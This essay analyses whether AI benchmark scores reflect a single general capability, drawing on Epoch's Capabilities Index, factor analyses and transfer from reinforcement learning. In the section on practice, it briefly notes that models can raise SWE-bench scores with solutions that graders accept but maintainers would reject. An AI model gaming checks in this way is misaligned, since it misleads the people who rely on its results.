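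In the deep world, models improve even at tasks that no developer has thought about, whereas in the contingent world they improve at those tasks only once someone pays for the training. More compute alone would not cross the effective FLOP gap in the contingent world, because developers would also need suitable training data for every kind of work in the economy.

AlphaGo, which could only play Go, is a precedent for the contingent world. Early language models are a precedent for the deep world, because they learned to predict ordinary text from the web and then beat specialised programs at a range of language tasks.

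Epoch counts the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic has concentrated on models that write code and carry out tasks, and those models have not been exceptional at advanced mathematics. If one ability determined everything, concentrating on code should have improved mathematics just as much. But the component is hardly larger than chance would produce, so Epoch gives it little weight. Epoch thinks developers' heavy investment in specialised training data, including simulated workplaces for particular industries, is potentially better evidence, because it would be an odd use of money if general improvements were enough. But training in a simulated accounting firm might also make a model better at many other tasks, in which case the spending would fit the deep world too.

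Real models are probably somewhere between these extremes. Thomson's theory and mutualism both describe intermediate cases, where work on one ability partly carries over to some others. Epoch expects AI to keep improving broadly even in a mostly contingent world, because developers have the money and the methods to work on everything at once. But the improvement would last only as long as they kept funding it, and progress on one ability would not reliably bring progress on the others.

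### Models released years apart

Epoch AI has also published the correlations between individual benchmarks. These are rank correlations, which compare how two benchmarks order the models and ignore the exact scores. Epoch kept only benchmarks for which every pair had at least five models in common, which left 15 or 17 (the page gives both numbers). The median correlation was 0.73. It made little difference whether two benchmarks came from the same category, such as mathematics or coding. Epoch's summary gives a median of 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, although its notes on method swap the two figures.

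Epoch warns that these numbers depend heavily on which models are tested. METR has measured models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any benchmark would put those two models in the same order, so METR's measure will agree closely with any other that covers a similarly long period. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, which are much closer in ability, so another benchmark could easily rank some of them differently.

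Krakauer tried to remove this effect. He collected the scores of 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though 58% of the possible scores were missing. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. For these models the first component explained 90% of the variance.

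He then fitted a straight line to the scores on each benchmark against release date. The date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. When he analysed how far each model was above or below the line, all ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, and the first component explained 77% of the remaining variation. So a model that scores higher than expected for its release date on one benchmark tends to do so on the others as well.

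This is better evidence for a real general factor than the 90%, but a straight line cannot fully remove the effect of time. By Krakauer's measure, progress sped up around the middle of 2024. When progress comes in a burst, models released just before it fall below the line on every benchmark, and those released just after are above it. Scores on different benchmarks would then correlate even if the abilities they measure had nothing in common. The 19 models also came from companies with very different budgets, which can raise or lower all of a model's scores together.

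Krakauer also analysed models released in the same period. For this he used four of the benchmarks, leaving out the graduate-level science questions.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

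He interprets the decline from 92% to 64% as the "fall" of the general factor. He argues that in 2023 every company followed the same recipe of larger networks and more data, so their models improved together. Companies then began to specialise, building models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering and models that use tools such as code interpreters.

The 64% is very weak evidence for a general factor because it comes from four models. Krakauer points out that the usual test for chance cannot be applied to so few. He shuffled the scores of the seven models from April to September 2024 thousands of times, which destroys any real relationship between benchmarks. One shuffle in twenty still produced a first component that explained 64% or more of the variance. With only four models, chance would produce a component that large even more often.

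The fall from 92% to 80% is better supported, and it was slightly larger, from 92% to 77%, when Krakauer used all five benchmarks and seven models from each period. But the earlier period lasted thirteen months and the later one only six. Models have more time to diverge in general level over a longer period, and a wider spread makes the first component larger, as it did in the model with a single ability θ. Krakauer's figures show scores on the competition mathematics benchmark rising by 34 points a year, although he thinks there is hardly any time trend within a period. Some of the decline may therefore reflect the shorter period rather than specialisation.

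When Krakauer pooled all the models and added them one by one in order of release, the first component always explained more than 90% of the variance on the four benchmarks. Its share peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%, so the pooled data show almost no fall. The second component was no larger than chance would produce in any sample he could test. The pooled data have the opposite weakness, since the early models are so much worse at everything that they keep the first component large.

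Krakauer also looked for specialisation by removing the first component and correlating what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were then negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that the general factor hides trade-offs, for instance between knowledge and programming. But much of the negative correlation follows from the arithmetic. The five benchmarks contributed almost equally to the first component, so removing it amounts to subtracting each model's average from its scores. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so a model above its average on one benchmark has to be below it on another. With five benchmarks, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

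Among the leftover scores, competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming at 0.53. These pairs resemble the broad abilities beneath g in people, but 19 models are too few to be sure of the pattern.

### Language models as test-takers

Psychologists usually try to test people who represent a larger population, but it is unclear what population the 39 models in Krakauer's table could represent. They are successive products, and each company designed its new models to beat the old ones. Companies may also withhold a model that does badly in their own tests, as Kearns points out, and the published scores would then leave out the failures. A result for the models of 2024 may not apply to those of 2026, whereas g has been much the same for a century.

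Most developers also train language models on large, overlapping collections of internet text, so the models tend to be strong on subjects that are well covered online and weak on others. Developers differ in how much of this text they use and how carefully they clean it, and a model that has learned from more of it will know more about nearly everything. These differences would make scores on different benchmarks correlate, giving a strong general factor of the kind Thomson described. The overlap in training text would not do this by itself, because scores can only correlate if models differ.

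Developers also know which benchmarks people will use to judge their models, and they work to improve on them. Similarly, if schools knew in advance which exams their pupils would take, the best-run schools would get high marks in every subject, and the marks would show a strong general factor that partly measured how well each school prepared its pupils. Human test-takers sometimes get coaching too, but rarely on the whole test battery. Some models may also have seen the questions and answers during training.

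Finally, benchmarks saturate. When all the best models score above 90%, the differences between them are small and mostly due to chance, so the benchmark stops correlating with others. Krakauer estimates that scores on his general-knowledge benchmark level off at about 94%. Researchers then move on to harder benchmarks, on which nobody has tested the older models. This leaves gaps in the table of scores and means that the 2025 battery differs from the 2022 one. Saturation tends to make the general factor look weaker, while the other three problems mostly make it look stronger, and nobody knows how nearly these effects cancel out.

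A developer can avoid several of these problems by training the same design at different sizes. Ilić and Gignac mention that the developers of Google's PaLM 2 trained versions with about 4, 7, 9.5 and 16 billion parameters and tested them on 27 benchmarks. Performance rose with size, though not at a steady rate on every benchmark. Because one group built all four versions, differences between companies cannot explain the improvement. This supports step 3 of the analogy, that more computation brings broad gains, more directly than any factor analysis of unrelated models. However, the evidence covers only benchmarks, and the range of sizes is far narrower than the gaps in Davidson's forecast.

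### Looking for an unusual benchmark

To tell the deep and contingent worlds apart, Epoch suggests finding a benchmark for an unusual skill that no developer has trained models on, and checking whether scores on it correlate with general capability. If they do, improvements must carry over from one ability to another. If they don't, models probably improved at other tasks because developers worked on each of them.

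This is hard to arrange in practice. Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders don't know what would be unusual for a model. Researchers also pay more attention to new benchmarks on which the top models do badly, so a collection of well-known "unusual" benchmarks is unrepresentative. If every model scores close to zero, the scores vary too little to show a correlation. Even a clear positive result would have more than one explanation, since the unusual task might share many small elements with ordinary ones, as in Thomson's theory. It would still support the forecast, because carry-over of any kind would help a model with work it wasn't trained for.

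Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, come fairly close to running this test, although they had a different purpose. They first analysed the scores of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance. They then gave ten recent models three tests that psychologists use on people:

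- Raven's matrices, the pattern puzzles, in one version with images and another with strings of characters.
- A test of spatial working memory, in which the test-taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens and tries not to open the same box needlessly.
- The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test-taker matches cards by an unstated rule, such as colour or shape. The rule changes without warning.

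The average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks, though with only ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.97. The result seems to favour the deep world, because there is little commercial demand for skills such as finding tokens in boxes. However, the tests were not new to the models. Raven published his matrices in 1938, the card-sorting test dates from the 1940s, and the image puzzles came from a public dataset. Only the character version was probably new, because the researchers generated it themselves.

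The image version of Raven's matrices gave the opposite result. Its correlation with the average of the standard benchmarks was only 0.09. Its correlation with ARC-AGI-2, another set of abstract puzzles, was 0.87, but only six models had scores on both. The samples are again tiny, and the true correlation with the standard benchmarks could be almost 0.7. Still, this is the kind of exception we would expect in the contingent world, where skill with images depends on separate work. It also fits the football critic's point that a system may lack an ability that every human test-taker has.

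The best models matched or beat the human volunteers on text, but in all three tests the models scored lower when the same kind of task came as a picture. People did not show this drop. They averaged about 81% on the image version of Raven's matrices in an earlier study, while nine volunteers got only 43 or 44% on the version with characters.

Haznitrama and colleagues also compared which versions of the tests were hard for people and which were hard for each model. The typical correlation between two people was 0.79. Only two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, matched people about as closely, at 0.72 and 0.79. For the other eight, the correlation was close to zero or negative. Those with negative correlations tended to do better on the versions people found harder. Only eleven volunteers took part, and the tests had few versions to compare. But if the pattern holds more widely, what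 people find difficult would be a poor guide to the order in which machines will master different kinds of work.

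## Whether AI competence has spread across tasks together

The forecast is a claim about how much tasks vary in difficulty for AI. What people find hard seems to be a poor guide to that variation, so the direct check is to measure how hard different tasks are for AI systems on a single scale. Nobody has done this for the whole economy, but Epoch AI has done it for several dozen benchmarks.

### A difficulty for every benchmark

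The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, in the same units. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relates them with the S-shaped curve of modern educational testing:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope sets how quickly the score rises with capability around that point. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once by finding the values that best fit the published scores, without using release dates or compute. Few models have taken both an easy benchmark from 2019 and a hard one from 2026, but the models released in between connect the two. To fix the scale, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

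WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract picture puzzles, have the same difficulty, 145.4. But ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML only 0.08, so scores rise faster with ability on ARC-AGI. A model with an ability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. For a model to get from 20% to 80%, its ability has to rise by about 35 points for WeirdML but only about 13 for ARC-AGI.

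The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which explains that the slope reflects how much the tasks within a benchmark vary in difficulty. Each benchmark is therefore a bit like a miniature economy. If its problems are all about equally hard for AI, a small gain in capability takes scores from low to high, as in the narrow-gap forecast. If some are much harder than others, the same rise in scores takes a larger gain.

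### From index points to years and compute

Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. The pace was closer to 16 points a year between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September 2026 flagship, which Epoch scored at 167.

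Index points can also be roughly converted into training compute. Ho and colleagues looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta used the same training recipe for the different sizes within a family, so differences in capability came mainly from compute. On average, ten times the training compute added about 0.39 units on their capability scale. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are 0.7 to 0.8 units apart on that scale and 20 points apart on the public index, so ten times the compute is worth about 10 index points. The results vary enough between families that the true figure could be 7 or 13.

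| Distance | Index points | Years at 14 to 16 points a year | OOMs of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI, from 20% to 80% | 13 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 1.3 |
| ARC-AGI, from 20% to 99% | 28 | 1.8 to 2.0 | 2.8 |
| WeirdML, from 20% to 80% | 35 | 2.2 to 2.5 | 3.5 |
| WeirdML, from 20% to 99% | 75 | 4.7 to 5.4 | 7.5 |
| Davidson's best guess for all cognitive work | 40 | 2.5 to 2.9 | 4 |

So two benchmarks of equal difficulty cover most of the range that Davidson thought plausible for the economy. The rows that end at 99% are the least reliable because they depend on the top of the curve, where differences between models are small and mostly noise. The Llama models also predate reasoning models, and the same increase in compute may now produce a different gain in capability.

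The distance between benchmarks on the index also matters. Epoch AI lists a version of GPT-5 mini at 142. It scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice papers for an American school mathematics competition, and 19% on FrontierMath. If both benchmarks had ARC-AGI's slope, they would lie about 13 index points apart, or less than a year of progress. If both had WeirdML's slope, they would lie about 34 points apart, or more than two years. Both benchmarks test only mathematics, and a mixture of all paid work would probably have a shallower curve than any single benchmark.

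All of these distances assume that one number describes a model's ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false and say they chose it for simplicity. The index still fits fairly well, accounting on average for 81% of the variation in models' results on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But it can't test whether abilities rise together, since it assumes that they do. If one skill lags behind the others, the benchmarks that need it simply appear difficult in the index.

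Ho and colleagues also think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the scores fit a very high difficulty about as well as a moderately high one. In December 2025 their hardest benchmarks, including Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, still looked well beyond the best models.

### The record of 2025 and 2026

The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. Within a year, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch declared the tier saturated (QbitAI, September 2026, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*). The best models gained about 20 index points over that period. A gain of that size would raise a score of 5% to about 78% on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, but only to about 21% on one with WeirdML's. Either the problems in Tier 4 were unusually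 close together in difficulty for AI, or AI improved faster at mathematics than on the index as a whole.

Other scores from about the same time were much lower. The November figures come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), which relays Anthropic's table for its model Claude Fable 5.2, so they are the developer's own claims, not independent tests.

| Test | Best reported score | Model | Conditions |
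|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | GPT-6 Astra, September | Corrected problem set |
| OSWorld 2.1 (operating a computer) | 89.3% | Claude Fable 5.2, November | Anthropic's figure |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 74.2% | Claude Fable 5.2, November | With tools, Anthropic's figure |
| FrontierSWE v2 (software engineering) | 69.9% | Claude Fable 5.2, November | Anthropic's figure |
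| AutomationBench | 53.9% | Gemini 4 Carbon, November | Anthropic's table |

These percentages are not directly comparable, because the tests differ in slope, meaning how quickly scores rise with the index. They may also have different ceilings, since errors in a benchmark's answer key keep even a perfect model below 100%. If AutomationBench's slope is between those of ARC-AGI and WeirdML, going from 54% to 97.6% would take 17 to 44 index points, or about one to three years at the current pace. That is a fairly large gap, given that developers care about all of these tests.

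A test score can depend as much on the harness as on the model. A *harness* is the software around a model that presents the task, stores notes and passes on the model's actions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports two scores for the same model on the same day, on unfamiliar puzzle environments that people can solve completely. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view. The higher score is arguably the one that matters for the forecast, because a business would use whatever harness worked best. But somebody has to build a suitable harness for each kind of work, and a count of FLOP does not include that effort.

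The contrast is sharper on long research tasks. By late November 2026, the blogger thezvi was reporting in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Yet in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Those agents were a few months older than the systems that produced the proofs, which accounts for some of the difference. The nature of the work may account for more, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line, but only an experienced researcher can tell whether an experiment answers a worthwhile question.

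Other weaknesses have little to do with how hard a task is for people. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) announced a benchmark that uses a complicated board game to test whether models improve through repeated attempts. Early results suggested that they struggle to. The same issue of thezvi's newsletter that reported the Riemann proof called AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing. That is one commentator's judgement, but language models have had more practice at writing than at anything else.

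The leading models also have different strengths. Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, with 65 in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. It had just overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon there, but Gemini still beat it on AutomationBench by 53.9% to 51.4%. Among 2025 models, Ho and colleagues found, as Epoch had, that Claude models were strong on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, and in several cases weak on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. In *AI #197* (December 2026), thezvi judged that GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways.

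Such differences between rivals may still be small compared with the distances in the forecast. Epoch AI calculates separate index values for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, and gives the example of a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. At the current pace, that 5-point gap equals about four months of progress. Gaps between abilities that appear in every developer's models, such as the gap between proving theorems and learning a game, look larger.

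### Measuring a profile

Researchers can measure several abilities separately if one number leaves out too much. Hendrycks and colleagues did this for their 2025 definition of AGI, which groups the Cattell-Horn-Carroll abilities into ten areas. Each area counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% matches a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27%. GPT-5 scored a little under 60%, with full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories.

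The total has a weakness, because it adds up areas that many jobs need at once. An accountant who forgot every client overnight would lose far more than a tenth of their ability to do the job. This is Kovacs and Conway's bottleneck argument applied to a machine. The profile is more useful than the total because it shows which ability might be holding back many kinds of work.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, start from the tasks instead of from a list of human abilities. They wrote 18 scoring guides, each for rating how much a question requires of one thing, such as knowledge, reasoning or metacognition (judging one's own thinking). A question can require a lot of knowledge and very little reasoning, or the reverse. The researchers compare these ratings with a model's successes and failures to obtain a profile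 of its abilities.

They tested this on 15 language models and 63 tasks. The profiles predicted whether a model would answer a given question correctly, and they beat other prediction methods most clearly on tasks and benchmarks that were new to the predictor. A method like this could in principle be applied to paid work by rating the demands of each task in the economy on all 18 scales and checking which tasks fall within a model's profile. The predictions would still be about questions whose answers a marker can score.

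*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, extends Epoch's method. It adds groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, to the table of scores. Most people do nearly perfectly on abstract picture puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single scale can rank people and models correctly on both. The researchers therefore gave each test-taker four abilities instead of one, and this version predicted held-out scores much better than the one-dimensional version.

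The four abilities and the standing of the best models in August 2026 were as follows:

- On scientific knowledge and reasoning, models had passed every group of people. The best model scored 81% on a chemistry test where experts averaged 43%.
- On agentic capabilities, meaning long tasks such as software projects and freelance jobs, models were just reaching the level of a skilled generalist.
- On fluid intelligence, which here means mostly picture puzzles, models had probably passed the average person but not the experts.
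- On older question-answering benchmarks, nobody had tested the newest models, so the human lead there means little.

Every model since 2023 has scored above the experts on the science axis. If trends continue, the best models will reach the experts on the fluid axis in spring 2027, about four years later, which gives a rough idea of the spread. Epoch put GPT-4 at 126 in March 2023, so those four years cover around 50 index points, or 5 OOMs at the conversion rate above. The science tests reward wide recall, which favors machines, and the experts' lead on the fluid axis may have shrunk since the analysis, which was done just before GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3.

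Only 6% of the possible scores exist, about six per test-taker, and the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new releases usually improve on old ones. Even with these assumptions, four of ten runs converged on a different answer, in which the best models were still below the average person on the fluid axis. The researchers also tried a version in which a task needs all its skills at once, as in the product rule of Kovacs and Conway, but it never converged. The published version lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, so it may miss the bottlenecks that matter for automation.

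### Strange intelligence

Some philosophers think the search for a better scale is misguided. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against what they call the linear model, in which AI progresses from narrow to human-level to superhuman along a single line. They build on Susan Schneider's idea of "savant systems", which surpass people in some respects and fall far short in others.

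They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and nothing in nature determines how much each should count. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and another equally sensible formula would give it a very different number. Human abilities are a poor standard too, because they are also only a selection of the possible ones. People learn languages easily but reason badly about abstract propositions.

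Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence familiar and AI intelligence strange, because AI combines abilities in ways people do not expect. For example, researchers can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by altering it too slightly for people to notice. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the classifier understands nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare them to optical illusions, which fool people without showing that they are stupid. They conclude that neither a bizarre failure nor a high score on an IQ test is enough to show whether a system has broad ability.

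The argument about arbitrary weights weakens the forecast less than it weakens claims about "general intelligence", because Davidson weights tasks by pay, and asking when AI will do all of them doesn't require ranking minds. The warning about drawing conclusions from one test is more relevant, although among AI models success on one benchmark does predict success on others, since the correlations are high. But the inferences people make about each other from one test fail for machines, since a machine that passes the bar exam may, as the football critic pointed out, lack abilities that any human lawyer has.

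*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* defends the simpler picture by comparing intelligence to size. "Larger" is also ill-defined, since a machine can be taller than a person but lighter, yet nobody doubts that some machines are larger than people. The essay argues that AI will similarly reach a point where it has no glaring deficiencies, and proposes calling that point AGI. A commenter expected some deficiencies to persist but thought that capable systems would learn to avoid what they do badly, as people turn on the light before entering a dark room.

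This is a good reply to anyone who thinks many dimensions make AGI impossible, but it doesn't support a narrow gap. If AGI arrives when the last glaring deficiency disappears, its date depends on the last ability to become adequate, which is likely to come later if there are more dimensions.

### Practice on one kind of work

The slowest-improving abilities lag less if training on one kind of work also improves the others. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers have concentrated this training on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

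Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that models get good at what they practise and at little else. He cites a company that builds training environments, which says each one takes an engineer a week and addresses a single observed failure. Much like Epoch, he reads this spending as a sign that skills do not spread by themselves. He also argues that most work lacks material to practise on. The internet is full of code, which is direct practice material for programming, but it has only writing *about* closing an investment round or negotiating with an armed group. Reed compares learning from such writing to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

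Reed also doubts that developers can simulate the missing practice. Software project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, so a model can raise its score without doing better work. In fields such as marketing or diplomacy, success depends on other people's reactions, which nobody knows until they try. He concludes that AI will not gain broad ability until companies use it across the economy and that use generates data.

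If he is right, the idea of effective compute needs revising. Reed cites other researchers who attribute most of the gains in efficiency to better data. Better data on programming makes each FLOP more useful for programming but does little for negotiation. A system would then have a different amount of effective compute for each kind of work, and Davidson's image of a single sea level rising over a landscape would not fit.

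The most direct evidence that competence does spread across tasks comes from *SWE-RL* (Wei et al., 2025), which applied reinforcement learning to a Llama model using only records of software changes. The model also improved on five other kinds of task, including mathematics and general language understanding. An otherwise similar model trained to imitate examples got worse on them on average. The first model's gains are real transfer, although all five tasks are written problems with checkable answers.

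The index's best score has also risen faster since reasoning models appeared, by 14 points a year compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024 and notes that it roughly coincides with the growing emphasis on reinforcement learning. This is some evidence that reinforcement learning helped with more than mathematics and code, because the index also includes chess puzzles, writing and general knowledge. However, its benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and developers shifted their spending as well as their methods to reasoning models.

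Ho and colleagues compared 9 benchmarks on which a major developer had published its own scores with 10 on which none had, all from 2024 or later. If developers improve only what they practise, models should look much more capable on the first group. The difference was 0.12 units, equivalent to a few months of progress and no larger than random groupings often produced. This is evidence against the most extreme version of Reed's view. It is weaker evidence against his actual claim, because the 10 benchmarks without developer scores still consist of well-defined problems that a computer can mark, and developers may have trained on similar ones.

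So the gains from specialised training do seem to spread, at least among problems that are similar in form. It is still unclear whether they spread to work with no clear right answer, and that question decides between the deep and contingent readings of benchmark scores. A model that could learn quickly on the job would need less transfer in advance. Reed replies that developers can't build such a model without a varied set of real problems to test it on. Epoch's board-game results suggest that they had not built one by mid-2026.

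### Capability, adoption and the 20% point

Davidson's gap begins when AI can readily perform a fifth of cognitive tasks, weighted by pay. This threshold measures capability rather than how many people use AI. A firm whose staff draft emails with a chatbot has adopted AI, but the chatbot may be doing a tiny share of the firm's work. AI could also pass the 20% point while most firms ignored it. Developers also hold some capabilities back. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, only to organisations it has verified, and OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers.

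The definition is partly tied to adoption, because it depends on whether organisations would profit from using the system. That makes the 20% point hard to observe. Nobody knows whether a firm could have profited from a change it did not make, and a firm that tries and fails may have chosen a poor harness.

Benchmarks cannot fill this gap yet. They over-represent mathematics and reasoning, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, and Epoch does not weight them by pay. A benchmark's difficulty is also set at the capability level where a model scores 50%, which few employers would accept. On the fitted curves, a score of 99% requires 22 more points of capability on ARC-AGI, or about a year and a half of progress, and 57 more on WeirdML, or about four years. Choosing a different pass mark can therefore move the 20% point by years, even with the same data.

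Some benchmarks resemble paid work more closely. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects, and GDPval, which uses the documents and other products of professional jobs. Both favour work that a person can deliver as a file. A fairer sample would include tasks from every occupation, in proportion to earnings, and people who do those jobs would judge whether the results were good enough. Until someone collects such a sample, forecasters cannot say whether AI has already passed the 20% point.
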